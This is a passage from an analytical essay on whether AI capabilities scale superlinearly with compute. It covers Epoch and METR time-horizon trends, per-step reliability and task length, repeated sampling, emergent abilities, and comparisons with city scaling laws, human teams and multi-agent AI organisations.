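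Reinforcement learning and every extra token in an answer take compute, which complicates the accounting of resources. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 took extra compute, and nobody outside OpenAI can calculate an exponent for it without knowing how much compute each stage used.

### Whether the capability index sped up

On Epoch AI's index, the best score among models without extended reasoning rose by 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score overall has risen roughly linearly by 14 points a year, from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

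Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the change with four measures: the index itself, the logarithm of the time horizon, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch's researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve using only earlier results, scored its forecasts for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. On the first three measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models brought a single jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

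WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models only five attempts per task to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly where developers could train for it. The evidence from WeirdML V2 is weak by itself, because it covers only about a year before reasoning models.

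Lewis suspects that changes in the benchmarks explain part of the speed-up in 2024. The same changes could have distorted both the index and the time horizon, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence of a speed-up. The WeirdML V2 results fit Lewis's suspicion as well as they fit Epoch's explanation.

In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and argues that the 2024 break was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original rate. Many people attribute the first break to reasoning and the second to AI's help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether reasoning could also explain the second, having reached Anthropic a year later. Either cause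 would make the line steeper, so the index alone is not enough to tell which is right.

Epoch calls the curves that bend upwards "superlinear" fits, meaning that scores accelerate over time. Spending on training, reinforcement learning and inference also grew over the same months, so scores may still rise sublinearly with resources.

### Returns to compute on four scales

A better test is to compare models that one developer built by the same method, on about the same quantity of data, in several sizes. Training compute is then roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Epoch AI's scores include a few such families: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. With Ho and colleagues' original units, 20 index points equal 0.84 of a unit, each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e* on a benchmark of standard slope, and each unit goes with about a fortyfold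 increase in time horizon. That gives these estimates:

| Comparison (billions of parameters) | Index points per tenfold compute | Exponent for odds | Implied exponent for time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 | 15.2 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 to 32 | 12.7 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 | 10.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 | 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Returns measured on the index are logarithmic or worse, since the second step up in the Llama 3.1 series raises the index less than half as much per tenfold increase in compute as the first. The odds of success grow sublinearly with compute. The length of task that models can complete might grow almost in proportion to compute, but the fortyfold conversion behind that estimate comes from newer models, and nobody has measured it on the ones compared here.

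The estimates are rough. Epoch's 90 per cent range runs from 89 to 105 for the smallest Llama 2 and from 106 to 118 for the largest, so the exponent of 1.0 could easily be well above or below one. Holding the data fixed also understates the effect of compute, because the best use of a larger compute budget includes more data. A benchmark that separates models sharply gives higher odds exponents. If a benchmark's slope were more than about 3.6 times the standard, the Llama 2 figure would exceed one, even with the same models and the same answers.

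Another argument for superlinear returns is that tiny reductions in a model's loss may bring enormous gains in ability. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki reported in a post that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4 did not, though its loss of 0.91 was only a fifth higher. If the scaling exponent for loss is 0.05, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the effective compute, so returns would be superlinear on any scale where ability rose more than 37-fold. The number of open problems solved would easily meet that condition because it starts near zero. But such a count has a built-in threshold, and the later model also had far more reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented on the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, people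 have only noticed the steep rise afterwards and cannot extrapolate it to a loss of 0.70.

The clearest superlinear exponent published for a program's ability is still the 1.3 for playing strength in the board game Hex, compared with 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago. No such exponent has been published for language models. Their best-measured relation by far is between compute and loss, and it is strongly sublinear. The upward-bending curves of 2024 and 2026 are plotted against date, so until the companies publish the compute behind each point, the curves cannot show whether the exponent is above one on some measure other than loss.

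## Reliability, repeated attempts and the length of tasks completed

Returns to computing power are most likely to look superlinear when measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A long task has many steps, so a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly increase that length.

### From accuracy per step to task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model completes at that rate:

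*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, ln *p* is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that can be completed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can seem to slow on short benchmarks while the length of tasks completed keeps doubling.

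However, accuracy is not a resource, so the formula alone gives no scaling exponent. If the error rate per step falls with compute *C* as *C*^−*a*, length grows as *C*^*a*, which is superlinear only if *a* exceeds one. With *a* = 0.3, ten times the compute halves the error rate and doubles the length, and a tenfold increase in length takes about 2,150 times the compute. Chaining steps together lets length keep growing as a power law while accuracy barely changes, but it does not raise the exponent above one. Pretraining loss falls with exponents much smaller than 0.3, though loss per token is not the same as errors per step. The rough time-horizon exponents for the Llama and Qwen families, between 0.3 and 1.0, would be estimates of *a* if the formula held exactly.

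### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models follow the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had the plan and the facts they needed, so their failures were errors in carrying out the steps.

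All but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, saw its chance of giving a correct total fall below half within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from each family.

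Accuracy fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that errors are independent. To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. Larger models still had this problem, although they largely avoided the separate loss of accuracy that comes from a long record without errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier errors.

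In another test, the models received many words at once, and the team searched for the longest list they could add up with 80 per cent accuracy. Models that answered directly could not get past about six words. Those that reasoned first did far better:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
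| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate per step if errors were independent. These 2025 results can't be used to estimate *a*, because the models also differ in design and training. A long sum is also an unusual long task, since several workers could each add up part of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes such work, and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

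### Half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's software tasks, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, which is then equivalent to the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

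The half-life model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 per cent horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, while the model predicts about three. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a factor of 5.5. People deviate even further from the model. In METR's data they succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 per cent.

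Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). One possible cause is that agents recover from early mistakes. Zhao objects that METR's curves cannot establish a decline, because some tasks are harder per minute than others, and averaging over them flattens the curve just as averaging over learners does. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate, yet the fitted curve implied a steeply declining one.

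If an agent fails at a constant rate, succeeding four times in a row at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Another analysis found that 83 per cent of METR's sets of runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from differences in which tasks it can do, and less from luck between attempts at the same task.

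In Zhao's model, this pattern means that failure becomes more likely as a task proceeds, the reverse of Ord's revised view. That reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption on two openly available reasoning models. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of this drop came from the longer lists the models had to read.

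### How recovery and fatigue change the exponent

The disagreement matters for returns to compute. Suppose the expected number of fatal errors in a task of *n* steps is *en*^*k*, where *e* falls as *C*^−*a*. The length completed half the time is then proportional to

*C*^(*a*/*k*)

A constant failure rate means *k* = 1, which gives the earlier result. If errors get rarer as the task goes on, *k* is below one and task length grows faster with compute. If long tasks make every step harder, *k* is above one and length grows more slowly. Curves fitted to METR's pooled results suggest values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, but the data on four straight successes suggest about 1.6. With *a* = 0.8, length would grow as *C*^1.33 at *k* = 0.6 and as *C*^0.5 at *k* = 1.6. The pooled values are weaker evidence because differences between tasks lower them.

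Correcting mistakes could also raise the exponent. If an agent repairs all but a fraction *m* of its errors, only a fraction *em* of its steps end in a fatal error, so repairing nine errors in ten lets it complete tasks ten times as long. A fixed *m* changes only the constant in the power law, but if *m* also falls as a power of compute, the two exponents add. For example, if *e* and *m* both fall as *C*^−0.6, task length grows as *C*^1.2.

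Researchers could test this mechanism for superlinear returns by counting errors and repairs in models of different sizes. The existing evidence is only qualitative. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and concluded that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the same failed action.

### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on each task, runs an AI agent on it six times, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 50 per cent success. In the original study, this horizon doubled every 207 days, and the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, but 130.8 days from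 2023 onwards.

The existing tasks can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit for the model's horizon, though it judged the model roughly on trend.

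In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on work that required judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

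The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Multiplying all horizons by the same number changes neither the doubling time nor a scaling exponent, so an exponent can also be known more accurately than any one model's horizon. Errors in the horizons would not be uniform if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

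Turning the trend into an exponent requires knowing how fast the resource grew. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that training compute grew three- to fourfold a year. A doubling time of 196.5 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, which would give an exponent between 0.9 and 1.2. The pace since 2023 is faster, at 6.9-fold a year, and would give an exponent between 1.4 and 1.8 if compute kept growing at the same rate as before. This higher exponent includes the gains from better algorithms, so its apparent superlinearity can't be attributed to compute alone. The comparisons within one model family gave an exponent of 1.0 at most.

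Reinforcement learning may explain the faster pace, as it may for Epoch's index. If so, growth may slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute and developers can no longer multiply it cheaply. Another possible reason is the use of human time as the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and steady improvement in ability would have made horizons grow quickly as models crossed the easier range. This would not explain the growth since then, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time.

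Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on agents' performance inside Google and OpenAI, using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) for the latter. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80 per cent success was 26.7 hours, while the companies' own data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The extrapolation relies on Epoch's index rather than METR's own tests of those models, and a company's daily work includes vague or even impossible requests, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing. Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. An exponent fitted to METR's tasks may therefore be too high for messier work.

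### The cost of longer tasks

The compute that agents use on each task has grown along with the compute used to train them. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026), Ord uses METR's charts of performance against cost and finds moderate evidence that spending per task has grown faster than the time horizon, so the cost per hour of human work replaced has risen. If cost grows as task length to the power 1.5, for example, ten times the spending buys only 4.6 times the length, and returns to spending are sublinear however fast the horizon rises over time.

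Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that a ten-hour task would cost more than a one-hour task even if a person did it, so a higher cost does not by itself mean that developers are using extra computation to extend the length of tasks agents can complete. The relevant quantity for Ord's question is an agent's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. If that share stays constant while horizons grow, length rises in proportion to spending and the exponent is one. If the share has to rise, the exponent is below one, and this kind of growth must stop when agents become more expensive than people.

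One could separate returns to spending from the effect of better algorithms by giving a single model several budgets and measuring the length of tasks it can complete with each.

### Trying again

The simplest way to use more resources on a task is to attempt it repeatedly. Suppose an agent follows Ord's original half-life model and a checker can recognise a correct result. The agent needs a success rate of 6.7 per cent per attempt to have an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It reaches that rate on tasks 3.9 half-lives long. A hundred attempts extend this length to 7.2 half-lives and a thousand to 10.5. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 3.3 half-lives, so returns are logarithmic.

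Retrying individual steps works far better. If a model is 99 per cent accurate per step, and a perfect checker allows a second try after each failure, the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The length of task the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 6,931. This takes only one more attempt per hundred steps, plus the checking, so returns are highly superlinear as long as the assumptions hold, but in practice they fail quickly. If the checker misses one error in ten, the length reaches only about 640 steps, and further retries hardly help. Without a checker, a model can take a majority vote among several answers, but Sinha and colleagues found that this only marginally increased the length of task completed.

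Benchmarks bring in many problems at once. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. Yet researchers who gave models thousands of attempts found that the average over a benchmark improves as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the mismatch in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They confirmed that failures on single problems do fall exponentially, and traced the power law to the spread of difficulty. If the density of problems with success rate *p* is approximately *Ap*^(*b*−1) when *p* is close to zero, where *A* is a constant, the average failure rate after many attempts is

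∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* *Ap*^(*b*−1) d*p* ≈ *A* Γ(*b*) *k*^−*b*

This is essentially the same integral that produces a power law from students who each learn exponentially. The easy problems are solved early, so most of the remaining failures are on problems with very low success rates. When *b* = 0.3, such problems are common, and halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts.

Researchers can separately measure what causes the exponent here. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of success rates from fewer attempts and used it to forecast the exponent, with about a tenth of the relative error they got by fitting a line to the benchmark average. The distribution also explained why some benchmarks do not follow a power law.

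The expected number of problems solved never grows faster than linearly with the number of independent attempts, because the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is at most *k* times the chance of success in one. In a 2024 study of repeated sampling by Brown and colleagues, a model solved 15.9 per cent of a set of software problems with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250, which corresponds to growth as the 0.23 power of the number of attempts. However, the reciprocal of the chance that every attempt at a single problem fails grows exponentially with the number of attempts.

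METR's results show that difficulty can vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help with the mixed group. Six failures do not prove a task is impossible, though, since an agent with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt fails six times in a row almost three times out of four.

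### Emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to an older debate about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which models scored near zero or no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, for instance, could hardly add or subtract multi-digit numbers. Because the scores of smaller models didn't predict these improvements, many people concluded that larger models might acquire abilities unpredictably.

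Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often created the jump. A sum with a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores improved smoothly. More than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option highest.

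The formula for task length shows when such a curve is superlinear. Suppose a task of *n* steps has *ne* fatal errors on average, and *e* falls with compute *C* as *C*^−*a*. The success rate is then about exp(−*ne*), and its exponent with respect to compute is *a* × *ne*. With *a* = 0.3, a model that makes five errors on average succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time and has an exponent of 1.5, so returns are superlinear. The exponent drops below one when the average falls to 3.3 errors, when the model still succeeds only about 4 per cent of the time. Returns are therefore sublinear throughout the range in which the model becomes useful.

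Later work has shown that scoring rules do not fully explain sudden improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a particular value, even on measures that gave partial credit. Smooth measures can also be hard to forecast. Another study by Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are much harder to predict from compute than the probability of the right answer alone, because the scores also depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options.

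## Cities, human teams and groups of AI agents

A model that attempts a problem many times resembles a crowd of people who never speak to one another. The expected number of problems such a crowd solves never grows faster than its size. People who talk, trade and share work might exceed that limit, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from cities.

### Wages, patents and roads

In 2007 Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, in *Growth, innovation, scaling and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities within the United States, China and several European countries. They treated a city as a labour market, meaning an urban core plus the districts that send it many commuters, and fitted a power law in population to each quantity. The exponents fell into three groups:

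| Quantity | Exponent β | Change per head when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs (US) | 1.34 | +27% |
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | +21% |
| Economic output (China) | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing (US) | 1.00 | none |
| Electrical cable (Germany) | 0.87 | −9% |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | −11% |

Housing and household water use serve individual needs and grow linearly with a city's population. Infrastructure grows sublinearly because neighbours share it. Wealth and innovation grow superlinearly, with exponents usually rounded to 1.15. Infectious disease also grows superlinearly, and people walk faster in larger cities, with speed rising as population to the power 0.09. Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that one social process underlies all these quantities, but did not derive its exponent.

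### From contacts per person to an exponent of 7/6

Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, supplied a derivation. Take a city of *N* people on an area *A*. Someone who travels a distance ℓ, and can interact with anyone within a strip of width *w*, covers an area *w*ℓ and meets *w*ℓ*N*/*A* people. If each meeting yields *g* on average, the output of the whole city is

*Y* = *gw*ℓ × *N*²/*A* = *GN*²/*A*

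where *G* stands for *gw*ℓ. If the area never changed, output would grow as the square of population. If area grew in proportion to population, output would be linear. The exponent therefore depends on how much denser cities become as they grow.

Bettencourt determines the density from the cost of movement. For a city to work as one place, its residents must be able to reach any part of it, at a cost proportional to its diameter, *A*^(1/2). Income per head, *GN*/*A*, has to cover that cost:

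*GN*/*A* ∝ *A*^(1/2), so *A* ∝ *N*^(2/3)

Putting this area into the first formula gives *Y* ∝ *N*²/*N*^(2/3) = *N*^(4/3).

An exponent of 1.33 is too high. The simple model lets people meet anywhere, but in a real city buildings occupy much of the land and people move along streets and other networks. The average distance between neighbours is (*A*/*N*)^(1/2). If the city adds about that much street for each new resident, the network covers an area

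*A*ₙ ∝ *N*(*A*/*N*)^(1/2) = (*AN*)^(1/2) ∝ *N*^(5/6)

Meetings now depend on the crowding of the network, so *A*ₙ replaces *A*, and

*Y* ∝ *N*²/*N*^(5/6) = *N*^(7/6)

The exponent 7/6 is about 1.17. Each person's contacts grow as *N*^(1/6), or 12 per cent with every doubling of the city.

The theory predicts exponents of 5/6 for road volume and 7/6 for economic output, without fitting either to data. Across 415 American urban areas, the measured exponent for road volume is 0.849 ± 0.038, which is consistent with the prediction. The exponent for economic output is 1.126 ± 0.023, so the predicted value lies slightly outside the 95 per cent interval. Phone records from Portugal also provide direct evidence for the mechanism. Schläpfer and colleagues analysed them in 2014 and found that the total number of contacts in a city grows as population to the power 1.12.

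The model fits innovation less well. Bettencourt accounts for how winding people's paths are with a fractal dimension *H*, which changes the exponent to 1 + *H*/(4 + 2*H*). Straight paths (*H* = 1) give 7/6, and even paths winding enough to fill the plane (*H* = 2) give only 1.25, less than the measured exponents for patents and private research jobs. Burgess also notes that the model does not cover the full range of exponents, and that it implicitly assumes streets and cables have enough spare capacity to absorb more traffic without jamming. In Gunther's law, contention of that kind limits the gain from adding processors.

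In Bettencourt's model, the energy a city uses to move people and goods also grows as *N*^(7/6). Output is therefore superlinear in population but only proportional to this transport energy.

### Other routes to the same exponent

Arbesman, Kleinberg and Strogatz (2008), in *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities*, left geography out. They placed residents at the tips of a branching tree, in which households join into blocks and blocks into neighbourhoods. The social distance *d* between two people is the number of levels one must climb to find a branch that they share. If every branch splits into *b* smaller ones, the number of people at distance *d* grows as *b*^*d*. The chance of knowing any one of them falls as *b*^(−*pd*), and the value of knowing them changes as *b*^(*vd*), where *v* is positive if people from different circles have more to teach each other. The tree has log_*b*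 *N* levels, so the output of the city is proportional to

*N* × Σ *b*^((1 − *p* + *v*)*d*), summed from *d* = 1 to log_*b* *N*

If 1 − *p* + *v* is positive, the most distant contacts dominate the sum, which grows as *N*^(1−*p*+*v*), and output grows as *N*^(2−*p*+*v*). If it is negative, close contacts dominate, a larger city adds almost nothing to the sum, and output grows linearly with *N*.

With *p* = 1.1 and *v* = 0.3 the exponent is 1.2, and a simulation gave 1.205. But the model does not fix *p* or *v*. If all contacts are equally valuable, it can produce any exponent between one and two, whereas Bettencourt's theory would have been wrong if output had grown as *N*^1.5. The tree also does not explain why infrastructure grows sublinearly, as *Superlinear and sublinear urban scaling in geographical network model of the city* (2014) points out. Arbesman and colleagues warn about extrapolation,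 because output that grows as *N* log *N* looks much like a power law with an exponent of 1.05, so a good fit does not prove that the true relation is a power law.

Other models reach similar exponents in different ways. In *Growing Random Geometric Graph Models of Super-linear Scaling Law* (Zhang, 2012), newcomers join a network only if they land close enough to existing members. With two dimensions for location and one for shared interests, the number of links grows as *N*^1.218. *How the geometry of cities explains urban scaling laws* (2019) starts from the fractal shapes of the street network and the population. In that theory, as in Bettencourt's, the exponents for infrastructure and output add up to two, and the American figures of 0.849 and 1.126 nearly do. Any theory in which people meet at random on the infrastructure has this property, because output then scales as *N*² divided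 by the size of the network. The sum therefore supports random meetings but does not show why infrastructure grows as it does. The review *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) finds no consensus on that question.

### Do the data show a power law?

In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), Shalizi reanalysed the output of 366 American metropolitan areas. A power law with an exponent of 1.12 accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in total output, measured in logarithms. This close fit is weak evidence for superlinear scaling, because twice as many people will produce roughly twice as much on almost any theory. Shalizi calculated that population would account for 94 per cent of the variation even if output per head had nothing to do with city size. For output per head, the same law accounts for only 24 per cent.

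Other curves fit the data equally well. The power law typically predicts a city's output per head to within 26 per cent, and so does an S-shaped curve that levels off in large cities. Guessing the same figure for every city gives an error of 30 per cent. When Shalizi generated artificial cities from the S-shaped curve and fitted power laws to their total output, the typical exponent was again 1.12.

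This criticism does not remove the superlinear effect. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent runs from 1.10 to 1.15, so output per head tends to rise with city size. However, doubling the population raises output per head by about 9 per cent, much less than the ordinary differences between cities of the same size. The data also cannot show whether the rise would continue in a city larger than any in the sample.

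When Shalizi controlled for the shares of output that came from information technology, finance, professional services and company management in the 133 areas with complete figures, the remaining effect of population on output per head was close to zero. Shalizi prefers an old explanation from economic geography. A surgeon's training is a fixed cost, like the microscope in the example of the small laboratory. It is expensive however many patients the surgeon treats, so surgeons settle where there are many patients, and professors of surgery settle where there are many surgeons.

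*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) answers that such an analysis is redundant. Large cities have specialised industries because they are large, so controlling for industry removes part of the effect of size. This is a fair answer, but it changes what we can infer from the exponent about adding people. If a bank moves its headquarters from a small city to a large one, the urban exponent rises but the country produces no more than before. Zhang cites a finding that economic output grows almost linearly with population across whole countries. We would expect this if part of the urban effect came from such moves, though countries also differ in many ways besides population.

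Migration of talented people would have a similar effect. Arbesman and colleagues mention that large cities may have a higher share of educated residents. Suppose the average skill of residents grows as *N*^0.06 because skilled people move to large cities. If total wages grow as *N*^1.12, only 0.06 of the 0.12 above 1 would then come from interactions between people after they arrive. Comparing the same people's pay before and after they move would help separate the two causes, which comparing city totals cannot do.

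### Where a city ends

Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested how much the exponents depend on where city boundaries are drawn. They divided England and Wales into 8,850 small districts, joined neighbouring districts whose population density passed a threshold, and then added districts that sent enough of their commuters to the resulting city. They drew over 20,000 maps by varying the thresholds. Total income grew linearly with population on all of them, and so did most of the other quantities.

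Patents were superlinear on some maps, but the exponent depended on the minimum city size. It was above one when the team counted only cities of more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 the data were consistent with linear growth. Some cities of over 180,000 people had no patents in the ten years studied, while Cambridge had far more than its size would suggest. Arcaute and colleagues suspect that London, which outperforms other places on most measures, draws on the whole country so heavily that it is hard to divide the country into separate cities. Their results count against a universal law but do not refute the American exponents. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) reports that in France the same quantities fall into different scaling classes under two official definitions of a city.

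Estimates of the exponent also depend on the fitting method. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, applied five statistical models to 15 data sets and found that the evidence for an exponent other than one depended crucially on how each model treated random variation. Because small towns far outnumber giant cities, a fit that weights every city equally mostly describes the towns, while weighting every person equally makes the fit mostly describe the largest cities. The two fits would roughly agree if a single power law held for cities of all sizes.

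### Ropes and open-source software

Teams are small enough for researchers to see who belongs to them and what they produce. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, collects several exponents for human groups. In Max Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, total force grew roughly as the number of people to the power 0.65, so eight people together pulled about as hard as four pulling separately. Among American listed companies, profit grows as sales to the power 0.77.

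Studies of open-source software have produced contradictory results. Sornette and colleagues reported in 2014 that project activity grew on average as the 4/3 power of the number of active developers, and as the 1.5 power in the Apache projects. In 2016, Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew.

The most likely reason for the difference is that "active developers" and "team members" are different resources. In a project with 20 members, for example, two might make four changes in a quiet week, and ten might make 50 in the week before a release. The number of active developers rises fivefold and activity 12.5-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.57, although the team has not grown. The approaching deadline brings in more people and makes each of them work harder. If the project then grows to 200 members, most of whom contribute only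 occasionally, and its busiest week goes from 50 changes to 250, the exponent for members is 0.70. Activity in the same project can therefore grow superlinearly with active developers and sublinearly with team members.

The measure of output matters too, because counting changes gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new feature, and a large project may need many small corrections to keep its parts working together. An employer can add members but cannot directly add busy ones, so the sublinear result, which is based on the number of members, is the better guide to returns on hiring.

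### Organisations of AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can copy one worker exactly and run the same task with teams of different sizes. Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. A lead agent, the "CEO", receives the task and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents share files, a message board and an archive of documents, and can read the full record of one another's work. Training rewarded every agent for the whole team's result, under a time limit that made parallel work worthwhile.

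On long tasks, the number of lines of code grew as *N*^0.41, where *N* is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, which allow many strategies, and 0.31 on tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. Communication grew much faster. Reads of the shared archive grew as *N*^1.13, close to the exponents for cities, and reads of other agents' records as *N*^1.87.

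Zarov and colleagues warn that *N* leaves out the CEO. If output were exactly proportional to the total number of agents, *N* + 1, a fit against *N* would give an exponent of about 0.73. A rough correction is possible by comparing each fitted curve at one specialist and at eight, which means two agents and nine:

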